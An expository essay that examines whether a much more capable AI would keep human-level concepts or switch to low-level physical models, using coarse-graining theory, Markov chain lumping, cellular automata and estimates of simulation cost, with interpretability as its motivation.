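# Would a capable AI replace high-level concepts with low-level physical models?

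## The argument and its five premises

A person who wants to know whether a neighbour will be home at six might consider that she finishes work at five, that she cycles, and that she mentioned a dentist appointment. The neighbour is also some seven billion billion billion atoms obeying physics, but nobody tries to predict her evening from the atoms. An AI system much more capable than people might reason about her as people do, or it might drop the concept of a neighbour and simulate the underlying physics. Researchers in AI safety have discussed versions of this question for more than a decade, largely because they want to check what a powerful system expects to happen by looking inside it, which is easier if the system represents things like the neighbour in a form people can recognise.

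The argument for expecting a capable AI to keep modelling a neighbour as a person is that doing so gives nearly all the accuracy that anyone can use, with a tiny fraction of the computation a physical model would need. An efficient system would therefore keep the concept of a person and use physics only to tune particular actions.

### Basic terms

A world model is the part of a system that represents its surroundings and predicts what will happen in them. The idea goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that living things carry working models of the world and try out actions on them before acting. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, described the current version to James Manyika as a model that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and a possible action.

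The term "world model" has no settled meaning. Some researchers judge a world model by how realistic its generated video looks, others by whether an agent that uses it performs better. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) values a world model by the quality of the decisions it makes possible. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines it as a compression of the physical world's state transitions under finite computing resources. Both choices bias the question about the neighbour. If a world model is valued by the decisions it makes possible, accurate detail that changes no decision is worth nothing. If it is a compression by definition, a complete atom-by-atom copy is ruled out from the start, and the only open question is what the compression keeps.

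A level is the degree of detail at which someone describes a system. LeCun lists levels from particles, atoms and molecules through cells and organisms to societies and ecosystems, and holds that each branch of science is defined by the level at which it works. Levels are relative. Newton's laws are high-level compared with quantum mechanics but low-level compared with the statement that a planet's orbit is an ellipse. A doctor who traces a patient's low mood to thyroid hormones is working below the level of the person but far above atoms. So the claim that an AI "will use lower-level models" means little until someone specifies the levels. In the dispute over the neighbour, the lower level is usually atoms or quantum fields, and a low-level physical model is one that computes behaviour from small physical parts of that sort. A high-level abstraction is a concept such as "person", "door"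 or "pressure" that summarises the parts.

A higher-level description leaves out information about the lower level. The microstate of a gas in a box, its full detailed state, consists of the position and velocity of every molecule. That is six numbers per molecule, or about 3.6 × 10²⁴ numbers for one mole of gas. Its macrostate is a summary in four numbers: the amount of gas *n*, the volume *V*, the temperature *T* and the pressure *P*. For a gas whose molecules rarely collide, the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates these four numbers, where *R* is 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. Without using the position or velocity of any molecule, the law gives the pressure of one mole at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre box as 8.314 × 300 / 0.025, or about 99,800 pascals, which is roughly atmospheric pressure.

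Coarse-graining means replacing microstates with macrostates and making predictions from the macrostates alone. According to the post *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, doing this well requires discarding information while still being able to predict some aspects of the system reliably. For example, the gas law predicts the pressure on the wall but not where any one molecule will be a second later.

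An internal representation is interpretable if people can recognise what it stands for. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes the easiest case, in which one neuron in a network tracks whether a diamond is in a room and an inspector can look at that neuron. In the hard cases, a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internals, and a tool built to find the concept may construct it instead. A system could therefore represent the neighbour, in a sense, in a form that people can't recognise.

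### The exchange of May 2022

A short version of the argument appears in a comment thread on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long written about AI risk. In May 2022 Thane Ruthenis posted *Agency As a Natural Abstraction* there, a self-described speculative essay on why training might produce goal-directed systems. The essay relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many kinds of mind learn roughly the same high-level concepts from the same world, including the concepts people use.

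Ruthenis gives the example of a door across the room. A person standing across from it can tell whether it is open, what shape it has and what it is made of, but she gets no information about the jitter of its individual atoms. If she walks up to it with an electron microscope, she gets different information and needs a different model. A taxi driver looking for the house needs no model of the door at all. People switch fluidly between such models as the task requires.

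One reader accepted the hypothesis but asked whether representations might go from interpretable back to inscrutable once a system is far beyond human ability, because it uses lower-level representations that people cannot access. The reader suggested that even a tiny gain in detail might compound if the system combines a great many representations to compute something complex. The reader also wondered whether it would be valuable to look for a theoretical limit, by trying to prove either that the computation needed to use such tiny details will never be feasible or that it will.

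The "again" probably refers to a curve drawn by Chris Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks and whose work the essay summarises. According to Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), Olah expected networks' concepts to become crisper as the networks improved, up to around human level, and then to stay crisp but become alien. Olah later commented, under the post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, that he had made the graph for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague intuition and that people should not take it too seriously. The curve also does not quite match the reader's worry, since an alien concept need not be a lower-level one.

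Ruthenis agreed that an AI may discover new low-level abstractions, but argued that it would use them alongside the high-level ones, which are already as efficient as they can be for the tasks people use them for. Modelling atoms instead would take dramatically more computation and improve the predictions little, if at all. The AI could still use a lower-level model to optimise one specific action.

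Eye surgery, for example, requires a physical model of the cornea to set the laser, and a model of patients, with their jobs, families and more or less urgent complaints, to decide whom to see first. A more detailed optical model would not help with that decision. Ruthenis compared this to Newton's laws, which people still use in some cases although they have ample computing power for a more fundamental theory.

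Ruthenis was more guarded about the theoretical limit, and thought that something like it was among the planned tests of the natural abstraction hypothesis. In the meantime, Ruthenis said, the hypothesis depends on assuming that the extra detail is not worth the extra computation. This is candid, but it leaves the central quantity, the value of the detail relative to its computation, unmeasured. Ruthenis did not reply separately to the worry about compounding, and the reader said that everything was clear, perhaps a little too early.

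Ruthenis gave an astronomical example elsewhere in the same thread. A general-purpose model receives an atom-by-atom description of the Solar System and has to predict roughly how Earth will move over the next year. It can keep modelling atoms, or it can treat each large body as a point mass and compute the points' motion with a standard numerical method, which takes far less computation and is only slightly less accurate. To switch, the model has to keep track of what "Earth" is as its representation changes from many atoms to a single point.

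Another commenter objected that a model which has discarded nearly all its information is no longer general. This is true of a system that permanently deletes the atom-level detail, but the objection is much weaker against one that can look the detail up or measure it again when a new question requires it.

### The premises

The argument needs five premises. Premises 1 to 3 are close to what Ruthenis wrote in reply to the reader, and premises 4 and 5 come from the essay above the thread.

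1. Detailed simulation costs far more than a high-level model of the same situation.
2. For high-level questions, the extra detail adds little accuracy.
3. Where detail matters for a particular action, a system can use it there and return to the high-level model afterwards.
4. Training leads systems to efficient models.
5. The efficient models are largely the ones people use.

The conclusion is that a much more capable AI would keep high-level concepts such as "person" and "door", and that these would stay interpretable.

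The argument needs both premise 1 and premise 2. Switching to a lower-level model is worthwhile when the gain in accuracy outweighs the extra work of setting up and running the model, with both measured in a common unit such as money or time. According to premise 1 the extra work is enormous, and according to premise 2 the gain in accuracy is tiny. A simulation that took enormous work might still be worthwhile if it doubled the accuracy of an important forecast, and one that took almost no extra work would do no harm even if it added almost no accuracy.

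A low-level model requires measurements as well as computation. LeCun said that describing his conversation with Manyika by quantum field theory instead of psychology would require measuring the wave function of everything in a cube around the two men before starting an enormous computation. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) gives the simpler example of a cannonball, whose path takes much less computation to predict with classical mechanics than with quantum mechanics. The essay adds that such inefficiencies matter less the more advanced the system is. This challenges premise 1, but how strongly depends on how much more the low-level model requires, which should be calculated rather than guessed for cases like a cannonball or a neighbour.

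The reader's point about compounding challenges premise 2. A thousand small corrections to a forecast may largely cancel if their directions are random, but not if they are all in the same direction. The exchange contains no reason to expect either case.

Without premise 3, the argument would imply that a capable AI uses only high-level concepts. Such a system would be poor at designing drugs or computer chips, and nobody expects that of a very capable AI. But the premise assumes that the system can tell when to switch to low-level models and when to switch back. Even LeCun, who favours machines with models at several levels, called the choice of level for each problem "a different story".

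Premises 1 to 3 describe how a system should use its computation, but a trained network does whatever it learned to do in training, so the argument needs premise 4 to reach a conclusion about actual networks. Ruthenis's essay makes this connection by suggesting that different systems tend to converge on the optimal way of doing something. That is plausible as a tendency, but it needs evidence from actual networks.

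The word "interpretable" in the conclusion depends on premise 5. Even if the other four premises hold, a system could arrive at efficient high-level concepts that no person has ever had. Ruthenis claims only that human concepts are as efficient as possible for the tasks people use them for, which leaves open what the efficient concepts would be for tasks that no human has attempted.

### Replacement, addition and divergence

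People who expect an advanced AI's concepts to become strange may mean any of three outcomes, and the argument applies differently to each.

Replacement means that the system drops high-level concepts and predicts from physics alone. It has no concept of the neighbour and only tracks atoms, some of which cross what people would call her doorstep at six o'clock. Addition means that the system keeps its concept of the neighbour and also learns more physics, such as how the coffee she drank at four is affecting her brain. Divergence means that the system still uses high-level concepts, but they differ from human ones. For example, it might forecast the evening from patterns of activity across the whole street, without distinguishing one resident from another.

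Christiano and colleagues discuss cases of all three. They picture a person's understanding of the world, and an AI's, as two networks of variables linked by probabilities. They hope for addition, which would extend the person's network to cover, for example, the behaviour of transistors, while "diamond" and "robber" keep their old meanings. In the worst case, the network that predicts best no longer contains the familiar variables.

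Their textbook example of replacement is an AI that models the world as atoms and the void, rather than the solid bodies and fluids people see. They find it useful for making up examples but do not think it very likely. If it did happen, they expect it would be one of the more tractable cases, because ordinary science is good at tracking how new structures implement old ones, and the translation back to familiar objects should be relatively easy to pick out. Their example of divergence is an AI that makes long-term predictions from alien principles of sociology, without reference to what individuals believe or want. They worry most about messier representations that are neither cleanly higher-level nor cleanly lower-level than human ones, and that a person might not recognise as abstractions at all.

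An older puzzle, in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, shows why it matters whether an AI replaces its concepts or adds to them. An ontology is the set of things and properties that a world model uses to describe the world. Suppose a designer gives an AI a goal about diamonds, and so about carbon atoms. A carbon atom has six protons in its nucleus, protons consist of quarks, and quarks may consist of something nobody has found yet. If the AI adds each deeper layer under the last, "carbon atom" still refers to the same things, but if each layer replaces the one before, the goal refers to something that its world model no longer contains.

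The argument directly denies only replacement. Premise 3 more or less predicts addition. Only premise 5 counts against divergence, which is the outcome the best-known sceptic, Eliezer Yudkowsky, expects. In his reply to John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he says he would not be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons inside an AI, but he expects the mismatch to grow in concepts tied to action and self-reflection.

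*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that everyday concepts such as "table", "dog" and "person" will probably keep their human form once a system has learned them well, while the concepts of fundamental theory will probably become alien. There may be no better way to identify a dog than by the features people already use. The essay's historical evidence is brief but fairly good. Since the ancient Greeks, people have changed their fundamental physics but have hardly changed their concept of a dog. New physics has mostly given everyday concepts a new underlying explanation without replacing them.

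Even then, the reader of 2022 might not get a system that people can understand. An AI could keep a recognisable concept of "neighbour" but make some of its predictions about a neighbour with an added model of brain chemistry that no inspector can interpret.

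## What makes a coarse-grained model a good one

Ruthenis weighs the accuracy that extra detail adds against the computation it takes, but defines neither. Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2015) define both in *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*. They wanted to help scientists choose the level at which to study a system such as a cell or an economy, which scientists have mostly done by intuition. In their framework, State Space Compression, the best summary of a system is the one that minimises a combined measure of error and computation when predicting what someone wants to know.

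### State Space Compression

Their first example is a flock of birds. Suppose it has 1,000 birds. The microstate, *x*, consists of the position and velocity of every bird. Each bird needs six numbers, as a gas molecule does, so *x* is a list of 6,000 numbers. It changes over time according to some rule, *P*, for how each bird steers in response to the others. If someone wants to predict only the position of the flock's centre of mass, that position is the observable of interest, and only predictions of it count for or against a model.

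The modeller chooses a set of possible macrostates and three maps:

- The compression map, π, turns the microstate *x* into a macrostate *y*.
- The macrostate dynamics, φ, carry *y* forward in time.
- The prediction map, ρ, turns the later *y* into a prediction of the observable.

Wolpert and colleagues suggest a macrostate of 15 numbers for the flock. Three give the position of its centre, three give its total momentum, and nine describe an ellipsoid fitted to its shape. The momentum is needed because the position of the centre does not show which way the flock is heading. The prediction map is trivial here because the first three numbers are already the answer.

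So 15 numbers can replace 6,000, provided that φ can accurately predict their later values. This is an assumption of the example and may not hold for real birds. For instance, a flock with half its birds veering left and half veering right can have the same 15 numbers as a flock flying straight ahead, but the two will soon have different shapes.

To compare one choice of maps with another, the authors add up two costs:

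*K*(π, φ, ρ; *P*) = κ𝒞(π, φ, ρ; *P*) + αℰ(π, φ, ρ; *P*)

Here ℰ is the prediction error, 𝒞 is the amount of computation, and κ and α are weights that convert the two into a common unit. The best maps are those with the lowest *K*. The prediction error is the average gap between the predicted and the true observable, which for the flock is a distance in metres. The average runs over future times, and the modeller can give the near future more weight. The amount of computation is the average work of running φ and ρ, plus the work of applying π once at the start.

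The work needed to start a model includes measurement. Wolpert and colleagues count measurement under computation for simplicity, although they say it may have nothing to do with computation as such. A model of every bird needs 6,000 measurements before it can run, whereas an observer might estimate the 15 summary numbers from a few photographs. LeCun's point about having to measure the wave function of everything in the room is therefore about 𝒞, even though the measuring happens before a computer runs the model.

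The paper does not specify how to measure either quantity. Computation might mean running time, the number of arithmetic operations or money, depending on the problem.

### Closure

After π produces the first macrostate, φ receives no further information about the birds. The macrostate must therefore contain everything its future depends on, a property called closure.

Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, describe closure as agreement between two procedures: running the detailed system and then summarising the result, or summarising first and then running the summary. If both give the same macrostate from every starting point, the summary is closed. The position of the flock's centre alone fails this test, because two flocks with the same centre can be flying in opposite directions.

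A Markov chain is a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. Suppose a neighbour moves between four places this way, with the following invented probabilities for where she will be an hour later.

| Now in | Kitchen | Bedroom | Office | Café |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bedroom | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Office | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
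| Café | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Suppose we merge the kitchen and bedroom into "home", and the office and café into "out", which reduces four states to two. The probability of being out an hour later is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 from the kitchen and 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 from the bedroom. The probability of being home an hour later is 0.3 from either the office or the café. So if we know the neighbour is at home, also knowing which room she is in does not improve our forecast of whether she will be home or out, for any number of hours ahead.

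Atay and colleagues cite the general test, a theorem from a textbook by Kemeny and Snell. Merging states into groups preserves the Markov property exactly when all states in the same group have the same total probability of moving to any given group.

The test is easy to fail. If the probability of going from the kitchen to the office rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and the probability of staying in the kitchen falls from 0.5 to 0.2 to keep the row's total at 1, the neighbour goes out with probability 0.5 from the kitchen but still 0.2 from the bedroom. "Home" then no longer has a single probability of leaving. If both rooms are equally likely, the best single estimate is 0.35, which is off by 0.15 whichever room she is in.

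To predict as well as possible, a forecaster who uses only "home" and "out" would also have to remember how long she had been home. If she is still home an hour later, she is probably in the bedroom, because people in the kitchen tend to leave. Her probability of going out in the next hour is then about 0.29 instead of 0.35.

The merged model is still useful, however. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If both rooms are equally likely, someone who knows only that the neighbour is home has about 0.93 bits of uncertainty about whether she will be home or out an hour later. Knowing which room she is in would reduce this by about 0.07 bits. Atay and colleagues use this kind of reduction to measure how far a summary is from being closed. It is also one way to state premise 2 precisely, because it measures how much the extra detail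 adds to the forecast.

Exact closure is uncommon. Merging the states of a Markov chain typically destroys the Markov property, according to *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024), and *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) notes that some chains have only trivial exact mergers. When exact mergers exist, there may be several. *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007) explains that finding them by checking every possible grouping is impractical for all but small chains. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways, and 20 states in more than 50 trillion.

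State Space Compression doesn't require good high-level concepts to be exactly closed, and there would be very few of them if it did. A summary whose predictions of its own future are slightly wrong has a higher accuracy cost, but it may still have the lowest *K*. Closure can also improve as a system gets larger. Atay and colleagues describe cases in which the mismatch between the two procedures is never zero for a finite number of parts but shrinks towards zero as the number grows, because random variation among the parts averages out.

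Closure isn't enough to make a summary good either. Wolpert and colleagues observe that some earlier definitions would accept a summary that assigns the same label to every microstate. Such a summary is perfectly closed, because the label never changes, but it gives no information about the flock. In their framework, it would need almost no computation but would be very inaccurate.

### How the best level depends on the price of computing

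Suppose three models predict the centre of the flock. The first tracks every bird, the second uses the 15-number summary, and the third uses only the position of the centre. The table gives invented figures for their errors and the operations they need at each step, leaving out measurement for now. Each model's total penalty is its error plus its number of operations times a weight, which corresponds to κ divided by α. The weight is the number of metres of extra error the forecaster would accept to save one operation.

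| Model | Error | Operations per step | Total at a price of 0.00001 | Total at a price of 0.0000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every bird | 0.1 m | 1,000,000 | 10.1 | 0.2 |
| 15-number summary | 0.5 m | 100 | 0.501 | 0.50001 |
| Centre alone | 5 m | 10 | 5.0001 | 5.000001 |

At the higher price, the summary's total is about one-twentieth of the total for the model of every bird. At the lower price, the model of every bird has the lowest total. Only the price of computing differs between the two columns.

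Two models tie when the penalty per operation equals the difference in their errors divided by the difference in their operations. The summary ties with the model of every bird at 0.4 / 999,900, or about 0.0000004, and with the centre alone at 4.5 / 90, or 0.05. The summary is the best of the three at any penalty between those values, which differ by a factor of about 125,000.

Premise 1 makes the denominator of that fraction very large, and premise 2 makes the numerator very small. If both are true, computing has to become extremely cheap before a low-level model is worthwhile, though neither premise makes the tie price zero.

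The best level also depends on the question. The 15-number summary is nearly useless for predicting where one particular bird will be. Suppose its error is 20 metres, about the width of the flock, while the model of every bird has an error of 0.3 metres. At the higher penalty of 0.00001, the totals are then about 20 for the summary and 10.3 for the full model. The full model is therefore better for this question, although at the same penalty it was much worse than the summary for predicting the centre.

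In *A quantitative definition of organismality and its application to lichen*, Libby, Grochow and colleagues (2016) applied the framework to a simulated ecosystem and found both kinds of dependence. A lichen is a partnership between a fungus and an alga, and biologists can reasonably treat either the lichen or its partners as the organisms. The simulation tracked 12 quantities, such as the numbers of free-living algae, free-living fungi and lichen communities of various types. To predict what share of the algae and fungi would have certain genotypes, the researchers fitted summaries with one to five variables, where each variable was a weighted mixture of the 12 quantities. They also counted the arithmetic operations each summary needed. By their formula, a forecast over 100 time steps takes 523 operations with one variable and 13,815 with five.

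As the penalty on computation increased relative to the penalty on error, the best number of variables fell from five to one. It skipped four because a fourth variable improved accuracy very little over three. The best choice of organism also changed with the question. Among three ready-made kinds of organism, free-living algae and fungi best predicted the genotypes in many of the conditions tested, but whole lichen communities better predicted the population of a predator that eats lichens.

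The best summaries were sometimes unfamiliar. In the best three-variable summary, two variables closely tracked the fitter species of free-living alga and fungus, but the third was a complicated mixture. This is weak evidence about concepts in general, because the study covered only a toy ecosystem and one family of equations. But it does show that nothing in *K* favours macrostates a person would recognise, so a low *K* doesn't support premise 5.

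If we didn't need to limit computation, we would have no reason to compress. When computation has a weight of zero, the model of every bird has the lowest total in the table, and this would be true even if it were only a millimetre more accurate. Libby and colleagues make the more general point that if accuracy were the only criterion, the best map would leave the microstate as it is.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. An observer with enough computing power can predict the grid many steps ahead by running the rule. An observer with less has to learn which patterns recur, how fast they move and what happens when they collide, and the number of patterns worth learning grows with the size of the grid. On this view, at least some high-level concepts exist because computation is limited.

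But a system with unlimited computing power would still have to measure the starting numbers. Suppose that measuring each one adds a penalty of 0.001, in the same units as the table. The model of every bird then has a total penalty of 0.1 + 6 = 6.1 even if its computation adds nothing, while the summary has a total penalty of 0.5 + 0.015 = 0.515. A system with enormous computing power and ordinary sensors could still do better with the summary.

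Ruthenis claims that human abstractions are already as efficient as they can be for the tasks people use them for. This takes into account that the best model depends on the question, but not that it also depends on the resources computation requires. Wolpert and colleagues note that computation uses a lot of a brain's energy and produces heat that it has to get rid of, so natural selection has had to solve the same optimisation problem that they describe. Human concepts are therefore, at best, efficient given the resources a brain needs for computation. A machine that needs far fewer resources per operation could have a different best level of detail for the same task.

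In the table, the price would have to fall 25-fold from 0.00001 before the model of every bird became competitive, which is a small drop by the standards of computing hardware. It would have to fall far more before a model of every atom became competitive. "Already efficient" is therefore a claim about a particular question and a range of prices, and anyone who makes it should say how wide that range is.

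### When a system has no shortcut

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, calls a system computationally irreducible if no method can find its state after a million steps substantially faster than working through all million steps. It might seem that no simple high-level model can predict such a system, and Wolfram has suggested that these systems are common in nature.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) tested this on cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each either black or white. At every step, each cell's new colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns one of the two colours to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

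The researchers divided the row into blocks and looked for a way to replace each block with a single coarse cell, so that the coarse row would follow a fixed rule of its own. They required exact closure, meaning that for every starting row, running the original rule and then replacing the blocks had to give the same result as replacing the blocks and then running the coarse rule. They found such a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules.

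Rule 146, the clearest case, produces a pattern that looks random. A coarse-grained version replaces every three cells with one, which is black only if all three were black. The coarse row then follows rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. A black region therefore loses one cell from each end at every step, so we can predict that a region 20 cells wide will disappear after 10 steps without running the automaton. Changing a few cells in the original row can alter the fine pattern over an ever wider area, but if the change leaves the coarse cells the same, the coarse future is the same too.

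Israeli and Goldenfeld's *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* describes rule 184 as a simple model of single-lane traffic. A black cell is a car, which moves forward if the cell ahead is empty and otherwise waits. Replacing each pair of cells with one coarse cell, whose value is the number of cars in the pair (zero, one or two), gives a closed model of empty road, free-flowing traffic and jams. "Traffic jam" is a high-level abstraction in the argument's sense, and it has its own exact rule in this model.

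These results show that complicated behaviour at a low level does not by itself prevent simple prediction at a higher one, but not that simple prediction is usually available. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 is the only one of the 256 rules with such a proof, and it can carry out any computation that a computer can. The study's one predictable coarse-graining of rule 110 says only that a certain five-cell pattern never appears after the first step, a result the study itself describes as trivial.

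Israeli and Goldenfeld found a better example among more complicated automata, a 14-state automaton designed by Albert and Culik that can also carry out any computation. Its coarse version tracks three kinds of persistent structure and ignores everything else. This result still depended on a choice Israeli and Goldenfeld made, which was to have cells stay unchanged wherever the original design left the rule unspecified.

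The count of 240 also overstates the result, because some of the coarse-grainings hardly simplify anything. For rule 110, a block of six cells has 64 possible patterns, and one of the coarse versions still has 63 states.

Every attempt to coarse-grain the remaining 16 rules failed, perhaps only for lack of computing power. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, later made the search much faster by abandoning each candidate as soon as part of it failed. With blocks of seven cells, a brute-force search would have had to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ candidates for each pair of rules, but they completed theirs on a laptop. They found 56 new ways to coarse-grain one of the 256 rules into another, all with blocks of five or six cells. They still found no way to coarse-grain any of the 16 rules, and it remains unknown whether one exists.

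Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that almost every automaton can be coarse-grained at a large enough scale, because the rule for a large block of cells must follow from the short rule for a single cell and is therefore far more orderly than a rule picked at random. Their numerical experiments support this, but they have not proved it. Wolpert and colleagues object that Israeli and Goldenfeld's study counts any exact coarse-graining as a success, without specifying what anyone wants to predict. Someone who needs to know where rule 110's black cells will be learns almost nothing from being told that one pattern never appears.

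Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that a level of description belongs both to the system and to the person describing it. The system determines which summaries are closed, and people choose among those according to their interests. This moderately supports the natural abstraction hypothesis. A capable AI studying the traffic model would have the same limited set of closed summaries to choose from as a person, but it might choose a different one if it wanted to know something else.

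### Memory and running time

State Space Compression is easy to confuse with the information bottleneck, a method from information theory that also looks for short summaries that predict well. When Wolpert and colleagues discuss its use for predicting a sequence of events, they write the quantity to minimise as

*I*[past; *R*] − β *I*[*R*; future]

where *R* is the summary and *I* is the number of bits that one thing provides about another. The first term is the amount of information about the past that the summary retains, which is a memory cost. The second is the amount of information that the summary provides about the future, and β sets how much that is worth. No term in the formula depends on how long it takes to get a prediction out of *R*.

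A model that takes little memory to store can still take a long time to run. A starting pattern of 200 cells for rule 110 takes only 200 bits to store, but there is no general shortcut to its state after a million steps. A large table of precomputed answers takes a great deal of memory but almost no time to use. The 200 cells score better under the bottleneck, while the table may well score better under State Space Compression if running time matters.

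The argument about the neighbour is about running time. Suppose researchers found that a trained network had discarded everything about her that was irrelevant to her evening. The network would have done well by the standard of the bottleneck, but it could still be running a long physical calculation on the remaining information. The finding therefore would not show that the network was using the concept of a person to save work.

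## What low-level simulation costs

For everyday objects, counting operations is enough to check premise 1, the claim that detailed simulation costs far more than a high-level model.

### From a ball to a neighbour

Molecular dynamics, the standard way to simulate atoms, treats each atom as a small body that obeys Newton's laws. At every step, the program calculates the force on each atom from the atoms around it and then moves the atom slightly. Chemical bonds vibrate so fast that a step can last only about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Performance of BioEmu in Understanding Protein Dynamics*, estimate that simulating a microsecond to a millisecond of a protein's motion takes 10⁹ to 10¹² steps.

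Suppose someone throws a 150-gram ball from a height of 1.5 metres, at 10 metres per second forwards and 10 upwards. If we ignore the air, the ball lands after

*t* = (10 + √(10² + 2 × 9.81 × 1.5)) / 9.81 ≈ 2.18 seconds

and travels about 21.8 metres. This takes around ten arithmetic operations, or a few dozen if the program first has to work out the two speeds from the angle of the throw. The ball contains roughly 10²⁵ atoms. Simulating the same flight atom by atom takes about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ steps, and so about 2 × 10⁴⁰ updates of single atoms. Even if the atomic model improved the forecast by a whole metre, it would only be worthwhile at a price below about 5 × 10⁻⁴¹ metres per operation. The flock of birds needed a price of about 4 × 10⁻⁷.

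A human body has about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, so simulating one second of the neighbour's life at 10¹⁵ steps per second takes about 7 × 10⁴² atom updates. The fastest supercomputers perform around 10¹⁸ operations per second. If each update took a single operation, such a machine would need about 2 × 10¹⁷ years, or 16 million times the age of the universe. One operation per update is far too low an estimate, because each atom feels forces from dozens of others. A forecast made at noon for six o'clock would also have to cover 21,600 seconds and include the street, the bicycle and the dentist.

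### Exact quantum simulation

Molecular dynamics is already an approximation, since atoms and their electrons obey quantum mechanics. Exact quantum simulation on an ordinary computer is much more demanding, because the memory required grows exponentially with the number of particles.

The simplest quantum particle, called a qubit in quantum computing, has two basic states, 0 and 1. Two qubits have four combinations (00, 01, 10 and 11), three have eight, and *n* have 2ⁿ. A quantum state assigns a complex number to every combination, and in general, separate descriptions of the qubits don't determine these numbers. Describing the positions and velocities of 50 classical particles takes 300 numbers, while describing the state of 50 qubits takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ complex numbers. Almost any operation on one qubit changes all of them.

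At the usual precision each complex number takes 16 bytes, so *n* particles need 2ⁿ⁺⁴ bytes. Simulating 32 particles takes 64 gibibytes, which a good workstation can hold, and 50 particles take about 18 million gigabytes. For 300 particles it is about 3 × 10⁹¹ bytes. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store about 300 gigabytes.

The first exact simulation of a general-purpose 50-qubit quantum computer came in November 2025. De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer*, ran it on 16,384 processors of the JUPITER machine in Germany. The processors had an eighth of the memory needed to store each complex number in 16 bytes, so the researchers used 2 bytes. This generally loses precision, but it did not for the sequences of operations in their benchmark. *Benchmarking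 Supercomputers with the Jülich Universal Quantum Computer Simulator* (2019) reports that an earlier version of the program had already reached the previous record of 48 qubits, so about six years of progress in supercomputers added two qubits.

A method called tensor networks can store a quantum state much more compactly if the particles are only weakly entangled, meaning that describing each one separately leaves out little. De Raedt and colleagues mention a simulator that handled up to 100 qubits by exploiting the structure of particular circuits, though it computed only a small fraction of the numbers in the state. These shortcuts, like the summaries of cellular automata, depend on the system and on what someone wants to know about it.

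### The usual approximations

Chemists rarely attempt exact simulation. Their most common substitute, density functional theory, replaces the joint state of all the electrons with a single density, which gives the average number of electrons around each point in space. According to *UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025), the computation then grows roughly as the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the atoms multiplies it by about eight. If a calculation for 100 atoms takes an hour, one for 1,000 atoms would take about six weeks, and one for 10,000 would take about 114 years. Each of these calculations covers one fixed arrangement of the atoms, and simulating their motion requires repeating it for every femtosecond.

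Engineers face a similar problem with turbulence. A direct simulation has to resolve every eddy, from the largest down to those small enough for viscosity to smooth away. The range of sizes depends on the Reynolds number, which is the speed of the flow times the size of the object, divided by the ratio of the fluid's viscosity to its density. By the standard textbook estimate, the number of grid points grows as the Reynolds number to the power 9/4, and the total computation grows roughly as the Reynolds number cubed.

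The air around a neighbour cycling at 5 metres per second has a Reynolds number of about 200,000, so simulating its turbulence directly would take on the order of 10¹² grid points. A cubic metre of that air contains about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules. "Direct" simulation ignores the molecules and treats air as a smooth fluid, so it is a coarse-grained model too. It is feasible in some cases because researchers first found that the molecular detail could be left out.

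### Is there a theoretical limit?

Physics partly answers the 2022 reader's question about a theoretical limit, and the answer is less favourable to Ruthenis than the arithmetic above might suggest.

The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated the maximum speed of a computer of a given mass. An elementary operation changes a physical system from one state to another that a measurement can distinguish from the first. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this change, which is shorter when the system has more energy. A computer with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. If a one-kilogram computer could use its entire mass as energy, *E* would be about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the limit would be 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the energy among many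 processors does not raise the total.

At that rate, the 7 × 10⁴² atom updates needed to simulate one second of the neighbour would take about 13 billionths of a second. So this limit doesn't rule out simulating a person atom by atom, at least in the classical approximation, even if each update takes thousands of operations. Lloyd warns that nobody may ever reach the limit. In an ordinary computer, nearly all the energy is in the mass of its particles and unavailable for computing, and billions of electrons register a single bit.

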